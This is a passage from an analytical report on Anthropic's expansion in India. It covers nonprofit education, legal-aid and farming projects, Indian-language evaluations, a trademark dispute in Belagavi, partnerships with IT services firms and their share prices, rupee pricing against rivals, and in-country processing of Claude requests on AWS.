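These numbers are counts of people and schools, and don't show whether students who practise with the tool do better in exams than similar students who practise with old papers or a teacher. Pratham is in a good position to find out, because economists have run randomised trials of its teaching programmes since the early 2000s. The planned expansion from 20 schools to 100 would be a good opportunity for such a trial. Some schools, chosen at random, would get the tool first, and the others would serve as a comparison until they got it too.

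*Anthropic、インドに最先端AIの応用研究拠点を設立へ* (Deshmukh, 2026), a summary of The Hindu's reporting, still listed Pratham among the users of Anthropic's models in early December 2026. The partnership had therefore lasted through the year, but the listing doesn't show whether the tool had reached 100 schools or improved students' marks.

Anthropic also works with the Central Square Foundation, another education nonprofit, on tools for primary schools. It offers technical advice, mentoring and API credits (free use of its models) to organisations that build personal tutors, coaching for teachers, or lessons that adjust to test results. This support costs Anthropic relatively little and could make its models the default choice for Indian education software. It could also be very useful to small nonprofits, because a chatbot costs more to run with every child who uses it.

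Anthropic introduces the education projects by noting that educational and instructional tasks make up 12% of Claude.ai use in India. That figure covers people who found the chat service and opened an account, while the children in Pratham's pilot use Claude through their school. Whether the projects succeed will hardly affect the figure, and a rise in it would be little evidence about children in poor districts.

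On the day the office opened, Adalat AI, a nonprofit that makes AI tools for courts, launched a national WhatsApp helpline that uses Claude to answer questions. India has about 50 million pending court cases, and people involved in them can wait months for routine news. They often have to go to the court or pay an intermediary to find out when the next hearing is. The helpline gives them updates on their case. It also translates legal documents, summarises them and answers questions about them in Indian languages.

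These tasks carry different risks. For an update, the software can look up the case in the court's records, and Claude only has to put the result into plain language. A hearing date is also easy to check against the record. To summarise a twenty-page order, Claude has to decide what matters, and a litigant who can't read the original won't notice if the summary leaves out a deadline. The most useful figures on the helpline would therefore include how often its summaries are wrong, as well as how many people use it, but Anthropic announced no target for either. The helpline can save people days of travel and lost wages, a considerable benefit for a labourer with a land dispute, but it can't shorten the queue, because the 50 million cases are waiting for judges and hearings.

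The farming work was at an earlier stage. Anthropic was "working towards deployments" of Claude with the EkStep Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. EkStep builds shared digital systems that many organisations can use for their own services. The partners plan to use OpenAgriNet, an open network for farming information and services, to give more farmers access to expert advice.

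Anthropic's figures explain the choice of agriculture. The sector employs nearly half of India's workers but produces nearly a sixth of its output, so the average farm worker produces only about a fifth as much as the average worker elsewhere. Better advice on pests, seeds or irrigation could therefore help a great many people on low incomes. But much of the gap comes from small plots, too little capital and unreliable water, which a chatbot can do little about. And a farmer who sprays the wrong chemical because of bad advice may lose a season's income. Anthropic gave neither a launch date nor a number of farmers for the EkStep project. Deshmukh notes that Digital Green, a separate nonprofit that advises farmers, was using Anthropic's models by December.

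Anthropic also helps nonprofits use Claude Code and Cowork in their own offices. The nonprofits include Noora Health, which teaches families to care for patients, and Intelehealth, which connects people in remote places with doctors. Office use is less ambitious than a national helpline and probably safer, because staff can check Claude's work before it reaches a patient.

### Ten languages

Most of the nonprofit projects depend on how well Claude handles Indian languages. AI models generally do better in English, largely because much more good training text is available in it. Around August 2025, about five months before Ghose's appointment, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to select better and more representative training data in ten languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu.

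Anthropic accurately describes the ten as among India's most widely spoken languages, but they are not exactly the top ten. The list omits Odia, which had more native speakers than Punjabi or Malayalam in the 2011 census. The October plan had promised Hindi and "nearly a dozen" others, slightly more than ten.

Anthropic said that by February 2026 the new data had improved its models and that it was still working on their fluency. It published no scores with that statement, so readers could not tell whether Claude had improved equally in all ten languages or mostly in Hindi, or how far any of them still lagged behind English. The claim is plausible, since more and better text usually helps, but the size of the improvement matters a lot to someone deciding whether to offer Claude to Kannada-speaking farmers.

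Anthropic is building new tests with two partners to measure this properly. Karya is an Indian organisation that pays people, many of them in villages, to produce and check language data. The Collective Intelligence Project is a nonprofit that works to give the public more say in how AI develops. Experts from Digital Green and Adalat AI are contributing knowledge of farming and law.

The tests will use tasks that matter locally, because a translated English test can miss what Indian users need. A model could correctly answer a question about American law translated into Marathi and still fail to explain an Indian land record. It could also identify the right pesticide but use a name that no farmer in the district would recognise. People who do legal or agricultural work every day can write realistic questions and judge whether an answer would help.

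Anthropic intends to make the tests public, but in February it gave no date. Publication would let outsiders check the claimed improvements and compare Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and Indian companies. It would also make it less of a problem that Anthropic is helping to design tests of its own product with organisations that use it. But public questions tend to end up in the training data for later models, which can then score well because they have memorised the answers. The partners could limit this by publishing only some of the questions and keeping the rest private for testing new models.

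### The company already called Anthropic

Anthropic Softwares Private Limited, a company based in Belagavi in north-west Karnataka, sued Anthropic over the name. It says it has used the name since 2017, four years before the American company was founded. Its founder told Reuters that it makes education and Wi-Fi products, according to *US giant Anthropic lands in legal soup over brand name in India*.

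The suit alleges trademark violation and passing off. In passing off, one business misleads customers into thinking that its goods come from another business or have a connection with it. The claimant generally has to prove that it has a reputation among customers, that the other side's conduct is likely to mislead them, and that this causes harm. Pratap, in *Belagavi court issues fresh summons to Anthropic PBC*, reports the Indian company's argument that Google and AI services now suggest the American company in its place, so that customers believe the two are connected or that one has replaced the other. (Anthropic PBC is the American parent company's legal name.)

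Anthropic Softwares asked for a temporary injunction to stop the American company from using the name in a way that suggested a link between them. On 17 January 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Ghose's appointment, the court refused to grant one before hearing from the American company. Anthropic Softwares had offered a newspaper report and a website notice as evidence of Anthropic's arrival in India, but its own court papers gave the defendant's address as San Francisco. The judge concluded that Anthropic had no establishment in India yet and that there was no imminent threat. The ruling concerned urgency and did not decide who has the better right to the name.

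The court also summoned Anthropic to a hearing on 16 February, the day the Bengaluru office opened. Nobody appeared for the company. The judge noted that it now had an Indian office and ordered a new summons to that address.

Much of the dispute since then has been about which company has to answer. Anthropic India Private Limited, the local subsidiary, appeared on 9 March and argued that it was a separate legal entity, as Lokmat Times' *AI giant Anthropic appears before Belagavi court in brand dispute case* (2026) reports. The judge ordered yet another summons, this time to the parent's American address, and adjourned the case to 23 March. According to All About Belgaum's *Belagavi Startup and Global AI Firm Face Off in Court*, the claimant's lawyer then planned to add the subsidiary to the suit. The subsidiary was still resisting this in June, as reported by Patel (2026), in *Anthropic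 India fights impleadment in Anthropic PBC trademark dispute*. ("Impleadment" is the legal term for adding a party to a case.)

By October the American parent had filed a written reply. It disputes the Belagavi court's jurisdiction, questions when the Indian company registered its trademark, and denies that anyone has shown customers were confused. The last point is probably its strongest. Indian courts give considerable weight to the first use of a name, which favors Anthropic Softwares (2017) over the American company (2021) if it can prove that it traded under the name throughout. But a small company can become hard to find on Google without customers mistaking it for another company. Mohammad Ayyaz Mulla, the managing director of Anthropic Softwares, also says that his company repeatedly received emails meant for the American one. If the court accepts this, it would be better evidence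 of confusion than search results, because it would show that people had mixed up the two companies.

The reply also acknowledged that the parent wholly owns Anthropic India, which led to the headline of Ghosh (2026), *Claude Makers Caught Lying In Indian Court Over Trademark Issue*. The headline goes well beyond the article's evidence. A subsidiary is normally a separate legal entity from its owner, so the two statements are compatible, as Ghosh also notes later in the article.

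Mulla alleges that Ghose stated in a sworn affidavit that the Indian subsidiary did not promote the American company's business, directly or indirectly. That would seem hard to reconcile with a Bengaluru office that recruits salespeople and helps customers use Claude. But this is an opponent's description of the affidavit, and the exact wording matters. International groups often split their work in a country between several legal entities, so Anthropic India Private Limited may not do all of Anthropic's work in Bengaluru. As of 23 October 2026, Ghosh had reported no final ruling on the trademark and no finding of deliberate dishonesty.

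## India's IT services companies: partners whose work Claude can do

Cognizant, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), three of the largest IT services companies, have agreed to use Claude and sell it to their own clients. TCS is the biggest in India, while Cognizant has its head office in New Jersey but most of its staff in India. All three earn much of their income by writing, testing and maintaining software, and Claude can now do a good part of that work.

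### How the companies earn money

An American bank that needs a new payments system can hire programmers itself or pay an Indian company whose engineers cost much less. In *Anthropic's AI plug-ins shake India's staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%*, Kumar M and Tandon (2026) describe a $283 billion industry that depends on putting large workforces on clients' projects. TCS alone had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

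Some clients pay for the time each engineer works, while others pay a fixed price for a finished project or a fee per transaction, such as each insurance claim processed. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that fixed-price and transaction work brought in nearly 58% of Cognizant's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up more than five percentage points from 2022.

The type of contract matters a lot when a tool makes engineers faster. Suppose a project that used to take 100 engineer-months takes 60 with Claude. For each engineer-month, the company charges $5,000, spends $3,500 on salary and overheads, and pays another $200 for Claude. These are illustrative round numbers, not any company's real rates.

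| Project | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Claude, either contract | $500,000 | $350,000 | $150,000 |
| With Claude, billed by time | $300,000 | $222,000 | $78,000 |
| With Claude, same fixed price | $500,000 | $222,000 | $278,000 |
| With Claude, fixed price cut by 30% | $350,000 | $222,000 | $128,000 |

If the company bills by time, it delivers the same software but loses almost half its profit, while if it keeps charging the same fixed price, its profit nearly doubles. But clients also know what AI can do, and will ask for a discount when the contract comes up for renewal. In this example, the company is better off with Claude only if the discount is below about 26%.

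The table also assumes that the company finds other paid work for the engineers it no longer needs on the project. If they sit idle, their salaries and overheads add $140,000 to the cost. The time-billed project then loses $62,000, and even the project billed at the full fixed price earns slightly less than it did without Claude. To profit from Claude, the company has to win more projects or employ fewer people.

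### What the companies agreed with Anthropic

Cognizant's agreement came first, in November 2025, two months before Anthropic hired Ghose. According to Anthropic's *Cognizant will make Claude available to 350,000 employees*, Cognizant would give Claude to "up to" 350,000 people and build it into the platforms on which its engineers develop clients' software. The headline omits "up to", and Anthropic omitted it again when it opened the Bengaluru office. In July 2026, Cognizant (2026) reported that more than 30,000 employees had completed Claude training, which is less than 9% of 350,000. Cognizant didn't report how many employees use Claude, which they can do without the training.

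The Infosys agreement followed on 17 February 2026, the day after the office opened. Anthropic supplies Claude, Claude Code and a toolkit for building agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as processing an insurance claim. Infosys supplies its Topaz AI services and engineers who know the clients' industries. According to Infosys (2026), the work was to start in telecommunications, with a dedicated centre for building agents, and later extend to financial services and manufacturing. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave no client names, price or staff numbers. Infosys developers were already using Claude Code, but the rest of the work was still planned.

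On 11 June, TCS became a "Global Premier Partner" in the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's group of consulting and services firms that bring Claude to their clients. Tarre (2026) reports in *TCS teams up with Anthropic on Claude for enterprises* that TCS gets early access to models and sets up a business unit for Claude. The two companies also sell together, according to the TCS press release reproduced by CIMdata. The title isn't exclusive, since Cognizant received it in July and described itself as one of a small number of holders. It is still useful in marketing, and TCS repeated it in October when it welcomed the processing of Claude requests inside India.

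TCS promised to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, about 8% of its workforce. Anthropic (2026) says that the work with TCS is "already underway", but describes all four examples in the future tense. Diligenta, a TCS business that serves more than 22 million British life insurance and pension policyholders, "will use" Claude to improve customer service. TCS iON, which runs exams across India, will offer Claude training and certification. In the same announcement, Amodei called India "our second-largest market", whereas in January Anthropic had limited that claim to Claude.ai.

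Cognizant has the most results to show so far. Its July examples include a system for a biopharmaceutical company that cut contract review time by up to 40% and extracted information with over 88% accuracy. More than one item in ten could still be wrong, so someone has to check the results. A second tool saves each insurance underwriter about eight hours a week. Cognizant says it reduces hours of research to about a minute, while Anthropic says "minutes". Neither company names the clients, so outsiders can't check the savings.

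Cognizant also sells AI from Anthropic's competitors. On 10 November 2026 it announced a group of more than 25,000 people to install and run Claude for clients. EconoTimes' *Cognizant Forms Claude Frontier Capability Group of More Than 25,000* (2026) notes that Cognizant disclosed no prices, customer agreements or schedule. Eleven days earlier, Cognizant (2026) had promised the same number of people to OpenAI, and it has another 18,000 for Google's Gemini. The three groups total at least 68,000 people, but by late October only about 45,000 employees had earned a certificate on any leading AI platform. The groups probably overlap or include many people who are still in training.

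It is hard to credit Ghose with these agreements. One came before she started and another a month after, and Anthropic's announcements of all three quote its global executives rather than her. She may well have helped with the TCS deal, which Anthropic presented as part of its commitment to India.

### The fall in Indian IT shares

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that let Claude Cowork automate tasks in legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis. Shares of software and data companies fell in the United States and Europe, and Indian IT shares followed on 4 February. Kumar M and Tandon reported that the Nifty IT, an index of ten Indian IT companies, fell 6.3% during the day and was heading for its worst day since March 2020. Mudgill (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI tool* that by that evening Infosys was down 7.2%, TCS 7.0%, HCLTech 4.2% and Wipro 3.7%.

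The decline continued for weeks. Rajeswaran reported for Reuters on 25 February that the IT index had fallen 21% so far that month and that its companies had lost a combined $68.6 billion in market value. The Nifty 50, which covers India's largest companies in all industries, had risen 0.4%. The IT index ended February down 19.5%, its worst month since 2008, according to Visit in Rajasthan's *AI shock hits IT stocks*, which cites ET Intelligence Group data.

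The plug-ins very likely set off the fall on 4 February, since shares in similar companies abroad had just dropped for the same reason. Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) describes a rout in stocks, bonds and loans that week. It is less clear how much of the month's decline the plug-ins caused. Infinity Compliance's *Nifty IT slides to four-month low* (2026) reports that investors were also giving up hope of an early cut in US interest rates. The index had already lost 12.6% in 2025. Outlook Business' *FIIs Dump IT Stocks Amid SaaSpocalypse Fears, Holdings Touch Four-Year Low* reports that foreign investors had been selling Indian IT shares since early that year.

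A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. In a simple model of steady growth:

share price = next year's payout to shareholders ÷ (return investors require − expected growth)

With a required return of 10% and expected growth of 5%, a share is worth 20 times next year's payout. If expected growth drops to 4%, the share is worth 16.7 times the payout, or 17% less. Slightly lower expectations for long-term growth could therefore account for most of February's fall, so the fall doesn't mean that investors expected the industry to collapse. A one-point rise in the required return would have the same effect, so the price alone isn't enough to distinguish fear of AI from worries about interest rates. It also isn't proof that a client had cancelled a contract or that Claude could do an engineer's job.

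Later share price movements do suggest that investors see AI as a threat to these companies. On 15 September, after AI executives called for slower development, shares in software companies rose worldwide, and HCLTech, Infosys and TCS were among the top gainers in Indian IT, Dugar reported for Reuters. But the relief didn't last for TCS, whose shares by 8 October had lost over a third of their value since the start of the year.

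### What happened to sales and hiring

The companies kept growing in 2026, but slowly. Between the June and September quarters, revenue rose 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and didn't grow at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). The figures for the first three exclude changes in exchange rates, which greatly affect companies that earn mostly in foreign currencies. Infosys' revenue grew 11% in rupees over the year, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026), but only 1.5% at constant exchange rates.

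In October, Infosys also lowered its growth forecast for the financial year from 1.5–3% to 1–2%. Its chief executive, Salil Parekh, said that AI was bringing growth but also pushing down prices, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Cuts FY27 Revenue Growth Forecast to 1%-2% as Pricing Pressure Persists* (2026). The company's figures are consistent with both effects. AI work made up 10.5% of its $5.145 billion in quarterly revenue and had grown 29%, or about $120 million, since the previous quarter. Total revenue grew by only about $60 million, so revenue from everything else Infosys sells must have fallen by about $60 million, or 1.3%.

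Some of that shift may be relabelling, because a company can start counting an existing project as AI work once its engineers use Claude or a similar tool. Companies also define AI revenue differently. TCS reports AI revenue of $3.1 billion a year, just over a tenth of its total, while HCLTech counts only what it calls "advanced AI", which came to $219 million in the quarter.

Hiring hasn't collapsed either. TCS added 4,258 employees between July and September, its third straight quarter of headcount growth, according to Business Today's *TCS adds 4,258 employees in Q2, marks third quarter of headcount addition* (2026). In Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026), Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs warns against reading this as a recovery in demand, because the companies take on most of their new graduates in the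 second half of the calendar year. He also sees no material evidence yet that AI has changed how the companies operate or staff their work, which counts against the more dramatic predictions on both sides.

### Less work, or different work?

On the day of the February fall, Ambrish Shah, an analyst at Systematix Group, argued that as Indian companies use Claude for important coding, they may depend less on large outside teams, which would reduce the IT companies' billable hours and margins. He also expects Claude to replace routine development and testing, which Indian IT companies use to train new graduates. Air India, for example, now writes software with Claude Code, some of which it could have bought from a company like TCS. The same reasoning applies to foreign clients, who matter much more to the industry.

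Prices already support part of Shah's argument. Dugar reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts and Indian IT companies increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours. Venu Lambu, chief executive of the IT services company LTM, said that rivals were competing for traditional large deals at prices that become "a bit unmanageable". The discounts may be approaching the point, as in the example above, where the supplier gains nothing from its faster engineers.

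Ravi Kumar S, Cognizant's chief executive, expects AI to bring more work. He says models are improving faster than large organisations can absorb them, and sees Cognizant as the "bridge" between the two. His case is strongest for old software. Many banks, insurers and airlines run on programs written decades ago, which few people still understand and which are expensive to replace. With a model that can read the old code and explain it, clients can afford projects they had put off for years. Travelport, a travel technology company, is using Claude in this way with Cognizant's help, and Gandharv reports the first phase is complete.

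Cognizant's best figures on modernisation come from a rival tool, Devin, an AI software engineer made by Cognition. A team of seven used it to convert old software for Odyssey Logistics, which saved 37% compared with the conventional approach. At that lower price, Cognizant would need nearly 60% more projects of this kind to collect the same revenue. The backlog of old systems is large, so demand could rise that much, but the slow growth at Infosys and TCS suggests that new work is only just making up for lower prices and lost volume.

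Amodei sided with the companies on whether clients will still need them. In the Infosys announcement, he said there was a big gap between a model that works in a demonstration and one that works in a regulated industry, and that closing it takes "domain expertise". He has a commercial reason to say so, since Anthropic wants these firms to sell Claude. But the argument is reasonable, because a bank needs someone who knows its systems and its regulator, and who will answer for mistakes. It applies much more to experienced engineers than to new graduates, who have little such expertise and have traditionally gained it by doing the routine work. Ghose has praised India's "extraordinary technical talent" and acknowledged that AI is taking over some routine tasks, without saying how many people the industry will need.

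The companies could do well while employing fewer people. Cognizant's revenue per employee, excluding trainees, rose by more than 3% in a year. A company with the same improvement and Infosys' forecast growth of 1–2% would need slightly fewer staff each year. N Chandrasekaran, the chairman of TCS, expects the company to have as many AI agents as human employees within three years, according to Outlook Business' *TCS teams up with Anthropic, plans Claude access for 50000 employees*. Job losses on this scale might not involve many dismissals. About 13% of TCS's staff, roughly 80,000 people, leave each year, so it could shrink quickly by hiring fewer graduates to replace them.

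## Revenue, rupee prices and rivals' offers

India's second place in use of Claude.ai gives little idea of how much Anthropic earns there. When it opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue in India had doubled since it announced its expansion in October 2025, but it didn't disclose the amount.

### A doubling with no base figure

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Willison (2026), a programmer who has collected Anthropic's statements about its run rate, says the usual method is to multiply the latest month by 12. A small run rate is easy to double. For example, if Anthropic earned $1 million in India in October 2025, a few new contracts worth a total of $1 million a month would have doubled it.

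Anthropic's total revenue doubled in the same four months. The company told Reuters in October 2025 that its annual revenue run rate was approaching $7 billion, according to ARY News' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025). On 12 February 2026, four days before the Bengaluru office opened, it put the figure at $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). India's share of the company's revenue therefore stayed about the same, though it may have moved a little, since these are all round numbers and "doubled" could mean 1.9 times or 2.3 times. The doubling in India isn't evidence that Anthropic was doing better there than elsewhere, and Ghose had been in the job for only the last month of the period.

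It is also unclear which customers Anthropic counts as Indian. Cognizant and TCS have staff in many countries, so their spending on Claude could reasonably count towards India or somewhere else. If India's total is small, including or excluding one or two such contracts could change it a lot.

After February the whole company grew even faster. Its run rate passed $30 billion by early April and $47 billion in May, as Willison notes, and reached a reported $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The best case in Anthropic's plans for 2026 had been $26 billion, ARY News reported the previous October. Revenue in India had to grow more than four and a half times between February and July to keep its share of the total, so even if it had tripled, its share would have shrunk. India has probably needed less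 growth to keep its share since then, because the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing.

### Spending in the Claude app

Dollar estimates are available for one small part of the business, spending in the Claude app. Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads and sales, put installs of the app in India at about 767,000 in September 2025, 48% more than a year earlier. Indians spent an estimated $195,000 in the app that month, up 572%, while Americans spent $2.5 million. Dataconomy's *Anthropic appoints Microsoft veteran Irina Ghose to lead India expansion* (2026) reported these estimates when Ghose got the job.

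Spending rose 572%, to 6.7 times its September 2024 level, which must have been about $29,000. Spending naturally grows faster than installs because subscribers accumulate. Someone who installed the app in March, for example, may still be paying in September. Some subscribers had probably also moved to more expensive plans.

At $20 a month, $195,000 pays for 9,750 Pro subscriptions. Fewer people than that probably paid through the app, since some will have bought a Max plan at $100 or $200, or paid for a year at once. Even 9,750 is small next to 767,000 new installs in a single month. Nearly everyone who downloaded the app must have used it free, paid somewhere else or stopped using it.

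The app figures are not enough to work out Anthropic's Indian revenue, because the $195,000 excludes web subscriptions and all sales to businesses. The missing amount could be large in India, where many users are programmers, who do much of their work on a computer and may well subscribe there too. Even in the United States, app sales of $2.5 million a month come to only $30 million a year, less than half a per cent of the company's run rate at the time.

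The app spending figures are more useful for comparing consumers in the two countries. India's app spending was about 8% of the American figure, but its use of Claude.ai in August had been a third of American use. Indians therefore spent a little under a quarter as much in the app for the same amount of use. If they are more likely than Americans to subscribe on the web, the true gap is narrower, but only a very large difference in habits would close it.

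### Prices in rupees

Until July 2026, Anthropic charged Indian subscribers in dollars. They also paid 18% Goods and Services Tax (GST) and a currency conversion fee of typically 2% to 3%, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Introduces Indian Prices For Claude AI Subscriptions*. The rupee fell from about 84 to the dollar in late 2024 to about 95 in May 2026. On those figures, the monthly cost of the $20 Pro plan, including the tax and fee, rose from roughly Rs 2,030 to Rs 2,300 over that period, although Anthropic's dollar price didn't change.

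In mid-July Anthropic introduced rupee prices for the Pro, Max and Team plans. The press reported three different prices for Pro, all of them correct. Pro costs Rs 2,000 a month when billed annually, or Rs 2,399 including GST when billed monthly. Open Magazine's *Claude AI Gets India Pricing In Rupees* lists Rs 2,033.05, which is the monthly-billing price before GST.

The table compares the new prices with an estimate of what the same plans cost before, assuming Rs 95 to the dollar, GST and a 2.5% conversion fee. The American prices are from Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. "5x" and "20x" mean five and 20 times Pro's usage limits.

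| Plan | US price before tax | Estimated old cost in India | Rupee price with GST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, paid monthly | $20 | Rs 2,300 | Rs 2,399 |
| Pro, paid yearly | $200 | Rs 23,000 | Rs 24,000 |
| Max 5x, paid monthly | $100 | Rs 11,500 | Rs 11,999 |
| Max 20x, paid monthly | $200 | Rs 23,000 | Rs 23,999 |

By this estimate, Claude became about 4% more expensive in India. Anthropic set its rupee prices at about Rs 102 to the dollar before tax, roughly 7% above the exchange rate, which costs subscribers more than they save on conversion charges and international payment fees. The press presented the change differently. Outlook Business' *Claude Pro now costs 2000 in India as Anthropic localises subscription pricing* correctly reports that it eliminates those charges and fees.

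They gain a predictable bill. If the rupee falls past about 99 to the dollar, the rupee price becomes cheaper than the old arrangement, and Anthropic bears the loss until it raises its prices. The company presumably chose the higher rate to protect itself against this, given the rupee's fall since 2024.

Before tax, Indians pay about 7% more than Americans for each of the Claude plans in the table. The gap looks much larger in Free Press Journal, at about $21 a month against $17 for Pro on the yearly plan, mostly because the Indian price includes GST while the American price excludes sales tax.

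The same markup applies to the standard Team seat for small organisations, which costs Rs 2,399 per user a month on a yearly plan or Rs 2,999 on a monthly one. A premium seat, with five times the usage, costs Rs 11,999 or Rs 14,999.

The launch was also more tentative than the headlines suggested. According to Rediff's *Claude AI Now More Accessible With Rupee Pricing In India* (2026), people familiar with the matter described it as a test for new subscriptions and part of a wider move to local prices in several countries. The idea was probably not Ghose's, then, though she may well have argued for including India early.

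For many potential subscribers, 4% probably matters less than how they can pay. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's most widely used digital payment system, lets people pay directly from a bank account with their phone. Anthropic launched its rupee prices without UPI, and in late November 2026 its *Paid plan billing FAQs* still listed only credit and debit cards for web subscriptions. People who subscribe in the phone app can use whatever Apple or Google accepts, which may include UPI.

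Pro also seems to have become slightly worse value since July. Free Press Journal then listed Fable 5, a model from Anthropic's most capable public line, among the models included with the subscriptions. On Anthropic's price list of late November, only the more expensive plans included Fable, and Pro subscribers had to buy usage credits to use it. An Indian programmer who wanted Fable as part of a subscription would need Max, which was about Rs 12,000 a month at July prices.

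### Cheap and free rivals

OpenAI introduced rupee prices in August 2025, almost a year before Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Rolls Out India Pricing; UPI Payments Now Accepted* lists the monthly prices at launch as Rs 399 for the budget Go plan, Rs 1,999 for Plus and Rs 19,900 for Pro. Claude Pro is the closest equivalent to ChatGPT Plus, and Claude Max 20x is the closest to ChatGPT Pro. If OpenAI's prices include GST, Anthropic charges about a fifth more for each of its two plans.

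The bigger difference is at the bottom of the range, where Anthropic has no equivalent to Go and its Pro plan costs six times as much when paid monthly. Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan* rules out standing discounts for individuals, though the company runs occasional promotions and gives eligible nonprofits lower prices on Team and Enterprise plans. A new graduate at a large Indian IT services company earns very roughly Rs 25,000 to Rs 30,000 a month, so Claude Pro would cost 8% to 10% of that person's pay, and Go less than 2%.

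OpenAI went further and made Go free for a year, only in India, as Dataconomy reports. The offer opened in November 2025, so the first free years were due to end in November 2026. OpenAI also accepts UPI. The launch report said this covered all its plans, but by October 2026 OpenAI's *Multicurrency billing* listed it only for Go and Plus. Students and ordinary office workers are most likely to buy those plans, so the restriction does little to help Anthropic. OpenAI was also planning a New Delhi office when Anthropic hired Ghose, according to SQ Magazine.

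Google and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, offered Indians free subscriptions through the country's two largest mobile networks, Jio and Airtel. In July 2025, Perplexity offered Airtel customers a free year of its Pro plan. In October, Google launched a deal with Reliance, which owns Jio, that initially gave eligible Jio customers 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan, including its Gemini models. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had also explored a partnership with Reliance before Reliance partnered with Google. It doesn't say which side lost interest or whether Anthropic had considered giving Claude away.

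A mobile network is a very good way to reach Indian consumers. India has over 700 million smartphone users, according to Dataconomy, and most have never paid for an AI service. The network already has an account for each customer and can offer the plan in its own app. Anthropic, by contrast, has to persuade each person to find Claude, try it and enter a card number.

Companies make such offers hoping that people will get used to a service and later pay for it. If a million Indians took the free year of ChatGPT Go and 5% of them stayed on at Rs 399 a month, those subscribers would pay about $210,000 a month, including tax, which is close to what Indians spent in the Claude app in September 2025. With 20 million people taking the offer, the total would be $4.2 million a month. OpenAI must also pay for the computing that all the free users consume, including the 95% who leave. The offer only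 makes sense on a very large scale, or if the company values the users for some reason other than their subscriptions, such as keeping them away from a competitor.

Anthropic's reluctance to match its rivals' free offers may lose it future customers. Claude's popularity in India depends on programmers, and students who spend a year with a free ChatGPT or Gemini plan may keep using it when they become programmers. But switching between chatbots is easy, and professional programmers often try several. Claude Code comes with Pro, so they may find the price of Rs 2,399 a month easy to justify even when a general chatbot is free.

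Worldwide, Anthropic has done well without a cheap plan. Axios puts OpenAI's August revenue run rate at $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion, but warns that the two companies may not measure revenue the same way. ChatGPT has far more consumers, so the comparison suggests that Anthropic can lose many of them to free offers and still do well as long as businesses keep buying.

The same is probably true in India. To bring in 1% of a $65 billion run rate, Anthropic would need about 2.5 million Indians paying monthly for Pro, more than 250 times the 9,750 subscriptions in the app estimate. Cheaper plans would attract more people but bring in less from each. Contracts with large organisations increase revenue much faster. If TCS paid the yearly-plan price of a standard Team seat for each of the 50,000 employees it promised Claude, the contract would be worth about $13 million a year before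 tax, over five times what Indians were spending in the app in September 2025. The real price is not public, and a customer of that size would normally negotiate a discount.

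## Processing Claude requests inside India

Many Indian banks, insurers and government agencies want their customers' data to stay in the country. Since 5 October 2026 they have been able to use three Claude models on servers in India: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and the smaller, cheaper Haiku 4.5. Amazon Web Services runs the servers, and organisations use the models through Amazon Bedrock. Lakshmi T points out that Anthropic rents the capacity and does not own the data centres.

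Anthropic had been exploring a partnership with AWS to keep clients' data in Indian data centres, according to an Economic Times report cited in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic May Store User Data in India as Local Claude Usage Surges*. Shinde (2026), in *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency*, reports that on 4 August Anthropic promised local processing in the "coming weeks". The service launched nine weeks later, though some of the August coverage, including NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*, had treated the promise as a launch. Business Standard reports that Reliance and CRED tested the service privately before it opened to everyone.

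In August Ghose called the plan to process Claude requests inside India "a turning point for enterprise AI in this country". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) announced India-only processing for two GPT-5.6 models on 18 August. A bank that wanted a capable American model on Indian servers could therefore use one of OpenAI's seven weeks before Claude became available there on the same cloud service.

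### One request from a bank

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Software splits the user's text into tokens, and the model then generates the answer one token at a time. The server has to hold the whole request in memory in readable form while the model runs, so a bank cares where the server is even if nobody keeps a copy afterwards.

Suppose a bank employee in Mumbai wants a summary of a customer's complaint about a failed payment. The bank's software sends the complaint over an encrypted connection to Bedrock in AWS's Mumbai region, a group of data centres. It also sends the bank's credentials and the name of an "inference profile", which specifies where AWS may process the request. The India profile's name begins with "in".

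AWS checks that the bank has permission to use the model, then picks a server in either Mumbai or Hyderabad, depending on demand. If it picks Hyderabad, the complaint travels there encrypted over Amazon's own network. A copy of Claude writes the summary, which AWS sends back to the bank's software. The copy runs in an AWS account that Anthropic cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

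The bank can't insist on Mumbai alone, because AWS doesn't offer Opus 5 from a single Indian region. Some banks' security rules block every region they don't normally use. If such a rule blocks Hyderabad, requests through the India profile fail even when Mumbai is available, as AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* warns.

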